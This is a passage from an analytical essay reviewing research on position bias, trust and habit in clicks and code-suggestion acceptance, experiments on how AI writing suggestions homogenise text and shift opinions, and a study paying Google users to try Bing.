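With β̂ = 0.1 instead of 0.3, for example, the two results appear to have relevances of 0.6 and 1.0, however many clicks the analyst collects. The problem is worse when trust grows with use. Suppose a company measures the parameters in January, and by June greater trust has added ten percentage points to every click rate. The January parameters would give relevances of 0.4 and 0.8 instead of 0.2 and 0.6, and the analyst would mistake users' growing trust in the ranking for a growing preference for both results.

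### Tests of the correction

Agarwal and colleagues tested their model on searches of emails and files stored online. Later papers report that the model described users' clicks better than one with position bias alone, and that a correction based on it significantly improved the rankings. The correction still used weights, so according to the later proof, it could not have removed all the bias.

Vardasbi and colleagues tested the affine correction in 2020 with partly synthetic data. It came closer than earlier methods to the best possible ranking, under varying amounts of position and trust bias. But such a test favours the correction if the simulated users click as the formula assumes, and real users may not. In their 2021 paper, an alternative that doesn't need α and β beforehand did better in some settings and equally well in others. It sorts the click rates at each rank into two groups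 and treats them as the relevant and irrelevant results. It assumes that the two groups are far enough apart to distinguish.

Oosterhuis (2022), in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, warned that corrections of this kind are rarely unbiased in practice. Real users do not follow the model exactly, the parameters are estimates, and analysts usually cap the largest weights, which steadies the results but adds bias. He also proved that such corrections can be unbiased only when the click rate is an affine function of relevance. Evidence from live systems is limited, but he cites work by Zhuang and colleagues on a real recommendation service that arranges items in a grid, where a model fitted to users' clicks as a whole worked better than existing corrections of individual clicks.

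The Cornell researchers had proposed a simpler remedy that needs no parameters. If a user skips the first result and clicks on the second, the analyst records that she prefers the second to the first. A click on the first result is not counted as a preference, so the method uses only clicks that go against the ranking. In the first phase, 80.8% of the preferences inferred this way agreed with a judge's, compared with 89.5% agreement between judges. In the second phase, swapping or reversing the results made no significant difference.

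They also tried recording a preference whenever a student clicked a result and ignored the one below it. By their calculation, a person who blindly clicked the first link every time would seem to express preferences that matched the judges' 62.4% of the time. A ranker's accuracy can therefore make unthinking clicks look like informed choices. The safer method also has a drawback, because every preference it records favours a lower result over a higher one. Oosterhuis and de Rijke note that position bias often leads systems trained this way to reverse the order users saw.

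### The psychologists' test of habit

Swapping results shows whether people rely on rank, but not whether they do so by habit. Psychologists test for habit by making the outcome of an action worthless. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, then puts the rat off the food, for instance by pairing the food with illness away from the lever. The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing it delivers no food, so the rat can't learn during the test that pressing now leads to something it dislikes. If the rat presses less than one that still likes the food, it had been pressing to get the food, and if it presses just as much, pressing has become a habit. Rats trained for longer are more likely to keep pressing.

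This has been difficult to reproduce in people. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts, using versions of four published tasks. Extensive training did not make participants more likely to keep responding once the outcome had lost its value. Two of the attempts repeated the only published experiment in which longer training had seemed to create habits in people. These failures are a reason not to assume that a developer accepts suggestions from habit merely because she has accepted thousands of them. They don't show that people lack habits, since laboratory training is short compared with months of pressing Tab, and the tasks may detect habits poorly.

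Students who saw the reversed search results could read the summaries and adjust as they went, so that experiment was not a test of this kind. Researchers could run a closer equivalent with a code assistant by asking volunteers to follow a rule against dense one-line lists for an afternoon, while the assistant offers them as usual. Even if the Python developer from the earlier sections likes dense lines or expects them to be correct, she has no reason to keep one that breaks the rule. If she accepts as many as before and leaves them in the file, habit is the most likely explanation. Researchers would have to wait until the end to point out violations, so that she doesn't learn from the reminders. They would also have to check whether she rewrites the lines she accepts, since she might be using them as starting points to save typing.

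### Varying the suggestions in an editor

An editor that shows one suggestion at a time has no ranks to swap, but the company can instead choose at random which of two models of different quality writes each suggestion, without showing the developer which one it chose. In the formula, *r* becomes the share of suggestions that suit her when she reads them carefully, which she could estimate later by reviewing a sample. Suppose 60% of the stronger model's suggestions suit her and she accepts 60% of all its suggestions, while 20% of the weaker model's suit her and she accepts 40%. The same calculation gives α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, so she would accept about three in ten suggestions that do not suit her.

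Comparing new users with long-term users would show whether β rises with use, provided the company accounted for users who had quit. A change in taste would alter *r*, not β, because the developer judges the sample by her present taste. The test therefore separates preference from the other sources of acceptance, but it cannot distinguish a preference she already had from one the assistant induced.

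The search model assumes that people look at a result before clicking on it, so inattention lowers the click rate. In an editor, inattention may raise acceptance, because a developer can press Tab on a suggestion she hasn't read. β therefore combines her expectation that a suggestion is right with her habit of accepting, and may also include lines she accepts to save effort. To separate expectation from habit, the company could tell a random half of users which model wrote each suggestion and how often that model's suggestions have been right. If users accept suggestions because they expect them to be right, those who know the weaker model's record should accept fewer of its suggestions. Users who accept out of habit would continue to do so, but this test couldn't distinguish them from users who ignore the label.

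### The cost of showing worse suggestions

These tests give some people something worse than the company could have given them. In the German experiment, students spent 37.6 seconds per task looking at a reversed page of results, compared with 16.5 seconds for a normal one. A bad line of code can do more harm than a wasted click because it may stay in the program, and the developers who most need studying are the least likely to notice it. Researchers should clearly exclude security flaws. A test limited to correct code in different styles would be much safer, but it would show only how far developers defer to the assistant on style.

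A smaller difference in quality between the two models harms users less but requires more data. To estimate α with a standard error of 0.05, the company needs about 1,200 suggestions from each model if their shares of suitable suggestions differ by 40 percentage points, as in the example, and about 20,000 from each if they differ by 10 points. Even 20,000 is very few for an editor as widely used as Cursor, but the estimate would be an average across many users, not a measurement of one developer's trust.

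Always showing the suggestion that the model rates highest also has a drawback. Keane and colleagues warn that a search engine that learns from clicks may overpromote a page that was popular early on, because its high position brings it more clicks. They mention partly random rankings as one solution. Users as a whole might therefore gain from occasionally seeing a worse result, but those who see it aren't necessarily the ones who benefit later. This is a good reason to use volunteers, or at least to tell users about such tests.

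## What writing suggestions change, and what remains when they are gone

An experiment can show what people write without help, which a log of accepted suggestions cannot. Researchers give everyone the same writing task and offer suggestions to a randomly chosen group. Because the choice is random, the unaided group's texts show what the other group would, on average, have written without suggestions. Any difference between the groups that is too large to be chance is therefore an effect of the suggestions.

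As with the holdout in MusicLab, this works only for averages, not for individuals. The unaided group also doesn't show how people wrote before such tools existed, because many of its members have had phones that predict words for years.

Suggestions can change the text, change the writer's own opinion or taste, or make her more willing to accept the next suggestion. A change in the text doesn't show that either of the other two has happened, because a writer can keep a convenient phrase without coming to like it. Researchers have to ask her, or observe what she does without the tool, to detect a change of opinion or taste. They have to offer the same suggestions to people with different histories of using the tool to detect whether use makes writers more willing to accept them.

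### Effects on the text

*Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020) describes an early experiment in which 109 people captioned twelve photographs on their phones, four with each of three keyboards. One keyboard always displayed three predicted words, one displayed them only when the model was confident, and one never did. The researchers called a word predictable if the model would have offered it before the writer typed its first letter. This test depended on the text and not on how people had entered it, so the researchers could apply it to captions from all three keyboards.

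Captions averaged 5.55 unpredictable words when suggestions were always visible and 6.69 when they never were, a difference of 1.14 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.60). They were also slightly shorter with suggestions, at 13.9 words compared with 14.6. Arnold and colleagues suggest two reasons. A writer may tap "man" where she would otherwise have typed "hitter". She may also skip a word, such as "green" in "green tennis court", when the keyboard offers "tennis". Saving effort could explain the first more easily than the second. If people had only wanted to type less, their captions should have been shortest when they had to type every letter, but those were the longest.

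*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) reports a similar effect between cultures. The researchers recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and to draft an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o offered suggestions of up to ten words to 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random. The researchers converted each essay into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the numbers in two lists are in the same proportions. The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. Suggestions moved Indian writing towards unaided American writing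 by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing towards unaided Indian writing by 0.12.

The statistical test behind these figures treated 6,960 pairs of essays as independent, but only 118 people wrote the essays, so the test understates the role of chance. Another analysis does support the result. A program trained to tell Indian from American essays was right 90.6% of the time for essays written without suggestions and 83.5% for those written with them. For the emails, which mention no dishes or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, so the suggestions seem to have affected style as well as subject matter.

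Whether the suggestions changed people's tastes is less clear. The model's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi. None of the 24 Indians writing without suggestions chose sushi, but it appeared in three of the 36 essays by Indians with suggestions. Christmas was always the first suggestion for a festival, yet the share of Indians choosing it was only slightly higher with suggestions (13.9%) than without (12.5%). Agarwal and colleagues consider a change in cultural preferences possible but say the numbers are too small for a firm conclusion. Also, someone who accepts "sushi" in a short paid exercise may not change what they eat.

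Acceptance rates in this experiment were a poor measure of how well the suggestions fit the writers. Indians accepted an average of 25% of the suggestions in a task and Americans 19%, even though the suggestions leaned towards American culture. Agarwal and colleagues think suggestions may appeal more to people writing in a second language, who would then be accepting them to save effort. Rejections were also hard to interpret, because writers made 68.8% of them within half a second, probably without considering the suggestion. A company that trains on such a log would count each of these quick rejections as evidence against the suggestion.

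*When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2026) came closer to isolating what writers bring to a task because it randomly varied the content of the suggestions. Its 414 participants wrote short stories either without suggestions or with up to three predicted words at a time. For each story with suggestions, these came either from a model that followed gender stereotypes or from one that went against them, for example by making a president a woman. In some scenarios, suggestions that challenged a stereotype led to more stories that challenged it, but such stories never outnumbered the stereotypical ones. Writers also overrode suggestions that challenged a stereotype much more often than suggestions that followed one.

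If the two models' suggestions were otherwise equally good, that difference must come from leanings the writers already had. A leaning may be an assumption, such as that a president is a man, rather than a taste. A code assistant could run the same experiment with new users by randomly offering either the four-line loop or the dense one-line list in similar places.

### Effects on opinion

Two projects collected people's writing and also asked what they believed. In the first, by Jakesch and colleagues, more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant that favoured one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people who used the biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote without AI, and significantly more likely to say that they held the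 same opinion.

Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues published a larger follow-up in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Its topics included standardized testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The researchers tested more than 2,500 people and again found that opinions shifted towards the assistant's bias. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions had a stronger effect than prewritten arguments, and that telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift.

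The comparison with ready-written arguments shows that reading a case for one side does not fully explain the change in opinion. The researchers' explanation is that users in effect write the biased view themselves, and people's attitudes tend to follow what they have written. But someone who has just defended a position may also report agreeing with it to appear consistent, and may return to her old view within days. So an opinion counts as an induced preference only if it outlasts the session.

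Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how suggestions come to direct an essay. They used the social media question again, with an assistant that argued for one side. They interviewed 19 writers straight after the task while replaying each writer's session, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Suggestions typically appeared when a writer had paused for two seconds, often before she had worked out her next point. She then spent her time judging the suggested idea, and often developed it in her own words. Writers did not notice this influence, and felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

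In the logs, a topic that had come up in the suggestions was much more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. This may be partly because the assistant continues what a writer has begun, so someone already heading for a topic would see suggestions about it. Still, if a rejected suggestion can supply the idea for the next sentence, a log of accepted suggestions misses some of the assistant's influence. What a developer types after dismissing a suggestion is also not reliable evidence of her own taste.

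### Taking the tool away

If a change in someone's writing persists after the suggestions are removed, she may have acquired a preference, a skill or a habit. If it disappears, the suggestions were probably a convenience, though her taste may still have changed if she came to admire a style she can't produce without help.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, ran the longest of these tests, with 61 students. Everyone worked unaided on the first day. For the next five days, 31 randomly chosen students used ChatGPT and the other 30 worked without it. On the seventh day, everyone worked unaided again. Each day the students listed unusual uses for an everyday object and proposed new features for a product. Raters scored the answers without knowing which group each student was in. The table shows the average novelty scores for the lists of uses.

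| Day | Group that never used ChatGPT | ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (everyone unaided) | 7.50 | 8.78 |
| 2 (first day with ChatGPT) | 30.77 | 41.55 |
| 6 (last day with ChatGPT) | 14.80 | 39.84 |
| 7 (everyone unaided) | 13.02 | 17.60 |

The ChatGPT group's lead fell from 25 points on day 6 to less than 5 on day 7 and was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.053). Between days 2 and 6, the ChatGPT group's scores hardly changed while the other group's fell by half, perhaps because the objects were harder or the students were bored. The growth of the lead over those days is therefore not good evidence that students were learning to use ChatGPT better.

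Liu and colleagues conclude that creativity returned to baseline on day 7 and was still there on day 30, when the students completed one more list. Their detailed results include two exceptions, both in favour of the former ChatGPT users. These students proposed more useful product features on day 7 (*p* = 0.021) and more novel uses on day 30 (*p* = 0.038), although another of the paper's tables shows nearly equal novelty scores for day 30. The exceptions probably mean little, because the ChatGPT group was already slightly ahead on both measures on day 1, and one or two of eleven comparisons may reach significance by chance.

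By day 30, the ChatGPT group had lost nearly all of its improvement, but its students still produced ideas that resembled one another's. On day 1, the two groups' answers were about equally alike, with average similarities of 0.36 and 0.35. The ChatGPT group's answers became more alike while the students used it, and on day 30 their similarity was still 0.39, compared with 0.33 in the other group (*p* ≤ 0.001). The students may have learned a common way of approaching such questions, which would be a skill or a habit of thought. There is little reason to call it a taste, because nobody asked them to choose between ideas.

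This result needs repeating with more people. On day 30 each student listed uses for only one object, a sponge, and the similarity within the unaided group had varied between 0.30 and 0.48 on different days. The 31 students form 465 pairs, so the *p*-value may also be too small, for the same reason as in the comparison of Indian and American essays. And the students were free to use ChatGPT during the month before the last test. If more of the former users did so, the test did not measure what remained after a month without the tool.

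*Borrowed or kept*, published in 2026, describes an experiment with a much shorter delay. Everyone first wrote an essay unaided. In the next phase, one group wrote without AI, another produced its own ideas before using AI, and a third mostly adopted what the AI wrote. Immediately afterwards, all three worked unaided. On a scale from 1 to 7, scores barely changed from the first essay in the group without AI (−0.02), rose slightly in the group that had started with its own ideas (+0.17) and fell in the group that had mostly adopted the AI's writing (−0.49).

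The direct adopters had done little writing of their own in the middle phase, so they may only have lacked practice. The researchers reply that the group without AI should then have benefited most from practice, and it did not, but they accept that their design cannot rule this explanation out. Their analysis also covers only 659 of the 900 people they randomly assigned, and the groups may no longer be comparable if different kinds of people were lost from each. If the decline is real and lasts, developers could accept more suggestions without any change in taste, because someone who now writes worse loops might settle for a suggested one she would previously have rejected.

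Outside writing, experiments that take the AI's suggestions away have produced mixed results. Baumler and Daumé cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which people decided how much to bid for a rental house. Explanations from a biased AI made their decisions more biased against Black hosts, but the effect disappeared once the suggestions were removed. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants classified tissue samples, first with an AI that was wrong about a particular kind of sample and then alone. The researchers expected people to keep repeating the AI's mistake, as participants had in an earlier experiment by Vicente and Matute, and found that a warning about AI errors made them repeat it less. Warnings did not help in the experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. One possible reason is that tissue samples have a right answer that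 a warned participant can look for, while questions about the death penalty are matters of opinion.

### Readiness to accept the next suggestion

A withdrawal test cannot detect a habit of accepting suggestions, because a person without suggestions has nothing to accept. There is also much less evidence about this habit. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, writers accepted 9.2% of the suggestions they saw in the first third of a task, 12.1% in the second and 15.9% in the last. Tasks took about three minutes on average. The researchers think suggestions may have become more useful as the model had more text to work from, but writers could also have learned to expect good suggestions, or they could have wanted to finish.

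Baumler and Daumé report that Biswas and colleagues tested the effect of earlier use more directly. People's experience with a language model in a language with little training data affected how much they relied on its suggestions when they later wrote in English. The most likely explanation is that people learned what to expect from the model. Models tend to write worse in such languages, and people may assume that the English suggestions will have the same faults.

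An experiment that measured all of these effects would need four groups. Let *Y*(*h*, *a*) be the average of some outcome, such as the share of emails that contain a stock phrase. Here *h* is 1 for people who have used the assistant for months and 0 for people who have not, and *a* is 1 if they have suggestions during the test and 0 if they do not. The total difference between experienced users with suggestions and new users without them has three parts:

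*Y*(1,1) − *Y*(0,0) = [*Y*(0,1) − *Y*(0,0)] + [*Y*(1,0) − *Y*(0,0)] + [*Y*(1,1) − *Y*(1,0) − *Y*(0,1) + *Y*(0,0)]

The first bracket is the immediate effect of suggestions on a newcomer, which the experiments with captions and essays roughly measured. The second is the change that remains without the tool. The third is the extra effect suggestions have on someone used to them, which would include any learned expectation or habit of accepting suggestions.

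Suppose newcomers use the stock phrase in 10% of emails without suggestions and 20% with them, while experienced users do so in 14% without and 32% with. Of the total difference of 22 percentage points, 10 are the immediate effect of suggestions, 4 remain without the tool, and 8 come from experienced users responding more strongly to suggestions. A company's log of its long-term users contains only the 32%, so the company can't work out these three parts from it.

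Liu and colleagues had three of the four groups. They could have estimated the third bracket too if they had let the unaided students use ChatGPT on one extra day, alongside the students who already had five days' experience. Five days is not much experience, but the comparison would have shown whether experienced users relied on ChatGPT more than newcomers did.

*Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing* (Li and Feit, 2026) proposes replacing some longer trials, which are expensive, with a simulated typist. The typist learns through reinforcement learning when it is worth checking the list of suggested words. A separate number represents how much the typist likes using suggestions, regardless of any time saved. The simulation can predict how people might adapt to more accurate suggestions, but it can't show whether months of use would change how much they like using them, because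 that liking is an input to the model.

### Asking people what they want

If logs don't show a person's reasons, another option is to ask her. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) tested whether such answers are reliable. They used GPT-5 to help write descriptions of 16 work emails, one for each combination of four features: urgent or not, hard or easy to answer, from a more or less important sender, and routine or novel. Fifty professionals each saw 15 pairs of emails and chose which email in each pair they would rather have an AI draft for. Afterwards they ranked the four features by importance.

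The 750 choices depended mainly on effort. Emails that were hard to answer had 13.68 times higher odds of being preferred. Across the 16 emails, effort correlated with the strength of people's preference at 0.597, while the correlation for urgency was about zero. Yet participants ranked urgency first, with an average rank of 2.06. The researchers suggest that urgent emails are easier to remember, and that "I had a deadline" sounds more professional than "I wanted to avoid the work".

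Lai and colleagues show that people said urgency mattered and then chose as if it did not, but calling this a complete inversion of preferences, as they do, is too strong. Effort had an average stated rank of 2.18, almost the same as urgency. They also found that urgency appeared in 20.3% of the explanations people gave while choosing, whereas 66% of people mentioned it when looking back on their choices. But the later answers covered 2.8 themes on average and the earlier ones only 1.03, so urgency's share of all the themes mentioned rose only from about 20% to 24%.

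To estimate the practical effect, the researchers predicted the choices using three sets of weights for the four features. Weights based on the stated rankings predicted 57.7% correctly, equal weights 58.9%, and weights based on people's behaviour 61.3%. The gap between the first and last is 27 choices out of 750, and it may overstate the advantage of the behavioural weights because the researchers derived them from the same participants' choices.

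People who were uncomfortable with AI had the largest gap between what they said mattered and what they chose. Their stated rankings had a correlation of −0.550 with the rankings implied by their choices. All of them put urgency first, which suggests that the group was small. Among people comfortable with AI, the correlation was 0.090, still close to zero. How often people used AI made no significant difference, so people do not seem to learn what drives their choices from experience alone.

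Lai and colleagues recommend that assistants learn from behaviour instead, including which suggestions users accept. Their evidence does not support learning from acceptances. A habit of pressing Tab can lead a user to accept a suggestion, but it could not have produced the participants' choices, because they chose between descriptions of emails with no suggestion on the screen. The experiment does support asking people to choose between concrete alternatives rather than to explain themselves. A company could show a user two complete drafts of an email, one in the assistant's usual style and one in the style of her older emails, and make each equally easy to pick. Her choice would show which she prefers now, but not whether the assistant had taught her to prefer it.

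## What Google users learned when paid to try Bing

Most Google users have little experience of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, so their preference for Google rests partly on a guess about Bing. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) paid some Google users to try Bing for two weeks and then had them choose between the two. They paid others to make Bing their default for two days, but didn't ask them to choose afterwards. Comparing these groups shows how many people stay with Bing because using it changed their view of it, and how many because they don't get round to switching back.

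### Four groups of Google users

In March and April 2024, the researchers recruited American adults through Prolific, an online survey panel. Of these, 2,354 installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used on their computer. The analysis covers the 1,461 who searched often enough, consistently used one engine beforehand and kept the extension for two months. About 96% of them used Google. The participants were younger and better educated than American adults overall, and people who take surveys for money may respond more strongly to small payments.

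The researchers randomly divided the Google users into four groups:

- The control group (52 people) saw instructions for changing bookmarks, which had nothing to do with search.
- The active-choice group (149) had to say which engine they wanted as their default, and then received step-by-step help with setting it.
- The default-change group (136) received an offer of $10 to make Bing their default for two days. Afterwards they heard nothing more about it, so anyone who did nothing kept Bing.
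- The trial group received an offer of $1 (74 people), $10 (895) or $25 (90) to use Bing for two weeks. At the end they had to make the same active choice.

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of the paper (2025) that they would have preferred to change the default silently, but browser extensions can't alter that setting. So everyone in the default-change group who switched had agreed to the change and seen where the setting was. After a silent change, even more people might have stayed with Bing without deciding to.

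### Who stayed with Bing

The table shows Bing's share of searches among people who had previously used Google. The trial group's figures leave out people whose Bing pages the researchers had altered, as described below.

| Group | While paid | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Control | no payment | 1% |
| Active choice | no payment | 2.5% |
| Trial | 60% | 22% |
| Default change | 73% | about 40% |

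Only 1.2% of the active-choice group switched to Bing (1.1% in the 2025 version). Of the people who accepted $10 to try Bing for two weeks, 33% kept it when they had to choose. The 2025 version gives both 22% and 17% for Bing's final share in the trial group, while the 2026 version gives only 22%. In the default-change group, people gradually returned to Google. Bing's share was 50% after one week and 44% after two, and it levelled off after about four.

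At the end of the study, the researchers asked a random sample of those who had stayed with Bing why. In the trial group, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it; respondents could give both answers. In the default-change group, 38% said they wanted to keep using Bing, while 42% said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort. In the 2025 version, these figures were 64%, 59%, 35% and 44%. The researchers' summary in ProMarket describes the 44% as people who simply forgot, but that figure also includes people who said changing back was too much effort.

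### How the groups separate the explanations

A log that records only which engine people use cannot distinguish someone who stayed with Bing after a careful comparison from someone who forgot to change it back. Allcott and colleagues built a model in which a Google user moves to Bing only if she reconsiders her choice and also thinks Bing is worth the switch. In simplified form,

Bing's share = (1 − φ) × P(*q* + *x* + *m* > *k*)

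Here φ is the share of people who never reconsider, which the researchers call permanent inattention, and P is the proportion of people for whom the inequality holds. *q* is how much better people believe Bing is than Google, and is negative if they think it is worse. *x* is a person's own leaning towards Bing, *m* is any payment for using it, and *k* is the effort of switching. *q*, *x*, *m* and *k* are all in dollars per two weeks.

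An active choice removes both φ and *k*, because everyone has to decide and gets help with the setting. Since it hardly changed Bing's share, *k* must be small, and the researchers estimate it at less than half a cent. But φ could still be large, because a Google user who never reconsiders, but would choose Google if she did, looks the same as one who has thought about it.

The active-choice and trial groups both had to choose a search engine, but only the trial group had used Bing first. The difference between 2.5% and 22% is therefore an effect of experience, which the researchers attribute to *q* in their model. People in the default-change group also gained experience of Bing but did not have to choose afterwards. Their higher final Bing share mostly reflects φ, which the researchers estimate at 34%.

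These estimates account for the 40% of the default-change group who were using Bing. Out of every 100 people, about 77 started on Bing. If 34 of the 100 never reconsidered, about 26 of them stayed on Bing without making a decision. About 21% of the other 66 would choose Bing after trying it, which adds 14 people and brings the total to 40. If those who never reconsidered had the same tastes as everyone else, about 7 of the 26 would also have chosen Bing. The remaining 19, nearly half of the 40, were using an engine they would have rejected if asked.

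That is close to the 42% who said they had forgotten or that switching back was too much effort. The calculation may overstate the problem. More people tried Bing in the default-change group than in the trial group, so more of them may have come to prefer it.

The model also shows that a small change in opinion can cause a large change in use. Before trying Bing, the typical Chrome user would have needed $3.20 to use it for two weeks, and afterwards $2.99 ($3.06 and $2.80 in the 2025 version). A change of 21 cents could shift the trial group's choices so much because many people were nearly indifferent between Google and Bing. An offer of $1 raised Bing's share to 31% during the trial, although $25 raised it only to 74%. Similarly, if a developer is undecided about many code suggestions, a little more trust in the assistant could lead her to accept many more of them.

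### Learning about Bing or getting used to it

The trial improved people's opinions of Bing, but the reason is less clear. Before the trial, people who accepted the $10 offer rated Bing's overall quality at −1.43 on average, on a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to 2 (Bing is a lot better). Two weeks later, the average had risen by 0.53, more than a third of the way to equality.

For half of the people offered $10, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results. Among those who accepted, Bing's overall rating rose by 0.16 when the results were reversed, compared with 0.54 when they were not. People's opinions therefore responded to what they saw, as learned expectations should. Those who saw reversed results rated the relevance of Bing's links only slightly lower than they had before the trial, so they had apparently expected Bing to be almost that bad.

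Reversing the results had a less clear effect on their choices. It lowered Bing's share after the trial by 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9, so the true effect could be anything from nothing to about 9 points. If people mainly stayed because they had found Bing's results good, reversing the results should have driven many of them away. Some may have stayed for Microsoft's rewards scheme, which pays Bing users up to $10 a month. Bing's privacy rating also rose by 0.47, although people learn very little about how a company handles personal data from two weeks of searching. It looks more like they came to like Bing more in general as they got used to it.

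Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that people may have learned about Bing or got used to it, and that either would raise its share. Their main model assumes that personal leanings stay fixed, so it counts any effect of experience as a change in perceived quality, even if using Bing had given people a new preference for it. In an alternative version, people get used to Bing during the trial and less used to Google. This version fits the same choices without anyone having misjudged Bing's quality.

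The 65 participants who already used Bing provide a little evidence against that alternative. The researchers offered 33 of them $10 to use Google for two weeks, and gave the other 32 only an active choice. Afterwards, Google's share was 16% in the group offered the trial and 18% in the other. If two weeks with any engine made people attached to it, the trial should have raised Google's share. But the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

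The active choice alone had raised Google's share among Bing users from 3.8% to 18%. Some of these users had evidently been using Bing before the experiment without preferring it.

### Why some learned choices should stay in the data

An analyst who wanted to know Google users' original preferences would look at the active-choice group, where Bing's share was 2.5%. One relying on logs from the default-change group would conclude that 40% wanted Bing. The trial group's 22% is a better guide than either figure, because those who had accepted the offer knew what Bing was like and everyone in the group had to choose a search engine.

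Some people moved to Bing after a trial because of what they had learned about it. If what they learned was true, their new choice was better informed than their old one. Others stayed only because they forgot to switch back. Removing every effect of exposure would reverse both kinds of change and restore a preference based partly on a mistaken belief about Bing's results. Likewise, resetting the Python developer's acceptance rate to its first-day level would discard whatever she had learned by checking the assistant's suggestions.

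The researchers used their model to estimate how much users would gain or lose from each kind of exposure. Making Bing the default in every browser would raise its market share by 39 percentage points but leave the average user $73 a year worse off, because many people who strongly prefer Google would never switch back. If browsers instead made Chrome users choose a search engine after two weeks with Bing, Google would lose 15 percentage points of market share, and the average user would be about 6 cents a year better off. In the version of the model where people become less used to Google, the same policy would leave the average user $2.30 a year worse off. The value of a trial therefore depends partly on whether people learn from it or only get used to something else.

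### A paid trial for a code assistant

An employer with licences for two code assistants could run a similar experiment. Suppose its developers all use assistant A. The employer could ask one randomly chosen group which assistant they want, pay a second to use assistant B for two weeks before choosing, and make B the default for a third. A control group would carry on as before. The employer could change the default without telling developers when it happened, which a browser extension could not do, but it should first get their consent to take part in the experiment.

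Suppose 5% choose B when simply asked, 25% choose it after a trial, and 60% of the third group are still using it two months later. Experience would then explain about 20 percentage points of the difference between the first and third groups, and failure to reconsider about 35. The employer would have to check that similar numbers had tried B in the last two groups, and interview some of those who stayed with it. A publisher could run the same test for a writing assistant, using two tools that draft emails.

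These results would concern the choice of an assistant, which developers make rarely, whereas they may respond to hundreds of suggestions a day. A default search engine stays in place if its user does nothing, but an editor usually discards a suggestion that the developer ignores. φ would therefore measure how many developers never reconsider which assistant they use, but not how many press Tab without reading. A developer could choose B after a careful trial and still accept its code out of habit. Her employer couldn't make her choose actively before every line, and even occasional questions would make her pay more attention than usual.

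It is also unclear whether using a tool more often makes people more likely to reconsider it. Allcott and colleagues estimated permanent inattention at 17% among people who searched a lot and 38% among those who searched less. The 17% estimate had a standard error of 18 percentage points, too large to establish a difference between the groups.

A trial of a rival assistant would also make it hard to separate beliefs about quality from taste in style. If B makes fewer errors and writes loops where A writes dense lists, a developer who keeps B may have learned that it is accurate, or she may have come to like loops. The employer could reduce this problem by offering two style settings of the same assistant and using only code that had passed the same tests. Accuracy would then be unlikely to explain her choice, though she might still choose loops because she had learned that they are easier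 to correct.

Two weeks may also be too short. Someone who searches for a fact can often judge the results within seconds, but an error in accepted code may not appear for months. If people had learned only half of what there was to know about Bing after two weeks, Allcott and colleagues' model predicts that longer exposure would move even more people to Bing. More experience with a code assistant could also lower a developer's opinion of it, because she sees the time it saves on the first day but many of its errors only later.

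## Choosing which preferences count when a system changes them

Deconvolution assumes that users' tastes stay fixed, so it cannot represent someone who comes to love film noir because a site keeps recommending it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) let tastes change in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They argue that before a company releases a new recommender, it should predict how the recommender would change users' preferences and judge whether that change is acceptable. Predicting the change is mainly a technical problem, but judging it depends on which of a person's preferences should count, since the ones she had before may conflict with the ones the system has given her.

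### Inferring a taste that changes

In their model, a user's preferences at a given moment are a list of numbers *u*, and each item is a list *x* of the same length. The item's value to her is *u* · *x*, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. At each step the recommender shows her a short list of items, called a slate, and she picks one. Seeing the slate can change her preferences before the next step, but the researchers do not specify in advance how.

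A neural network learns these changes in preference from logs. It takes a user's past slates and choices and outputs a set of possible current preferences, each with a probability. A fixed formula uses these to predict her choice from the next slate, and training adjusts the network until the predictions match the logged choices. Because the logs don't record preferences, the network learns to output the ones that best explain the choices.

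To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers have it produce a slate. They then simulate the user's pick and add both the slate and the pick to her history as if they had happened. They repeat this for as many steps as they want to look ahead. Because each simulated pick is partly random, they run the whole forecast many times.

Carroll and colleagues also describe a version in which one network estimates a user's initial preferences from her later choices, and another simulates how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. With suitable logs, a company could estimate what a particular developer would like today if she had used a different assistant, whereas a holdout gives only averages. Nobody could check the estimate for one developer, but the company could compare the average of many estimates with a holdout.

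### The rule that links choices to tastes

The inference depends on an assumption about how people choose, called the conditional logit model. In its simplest form,

P(user picks *x*) = e^(β *u*·*x*) / (sum of e^(β *u*·*y*) over every item *y* on the slate)

where β measures how consistently she picks what she values most. If a slate has two items worth 0.80 and 0.26 to her, she picks the better one 63% of the time when β is 1 and 90% of the time when β is 4.

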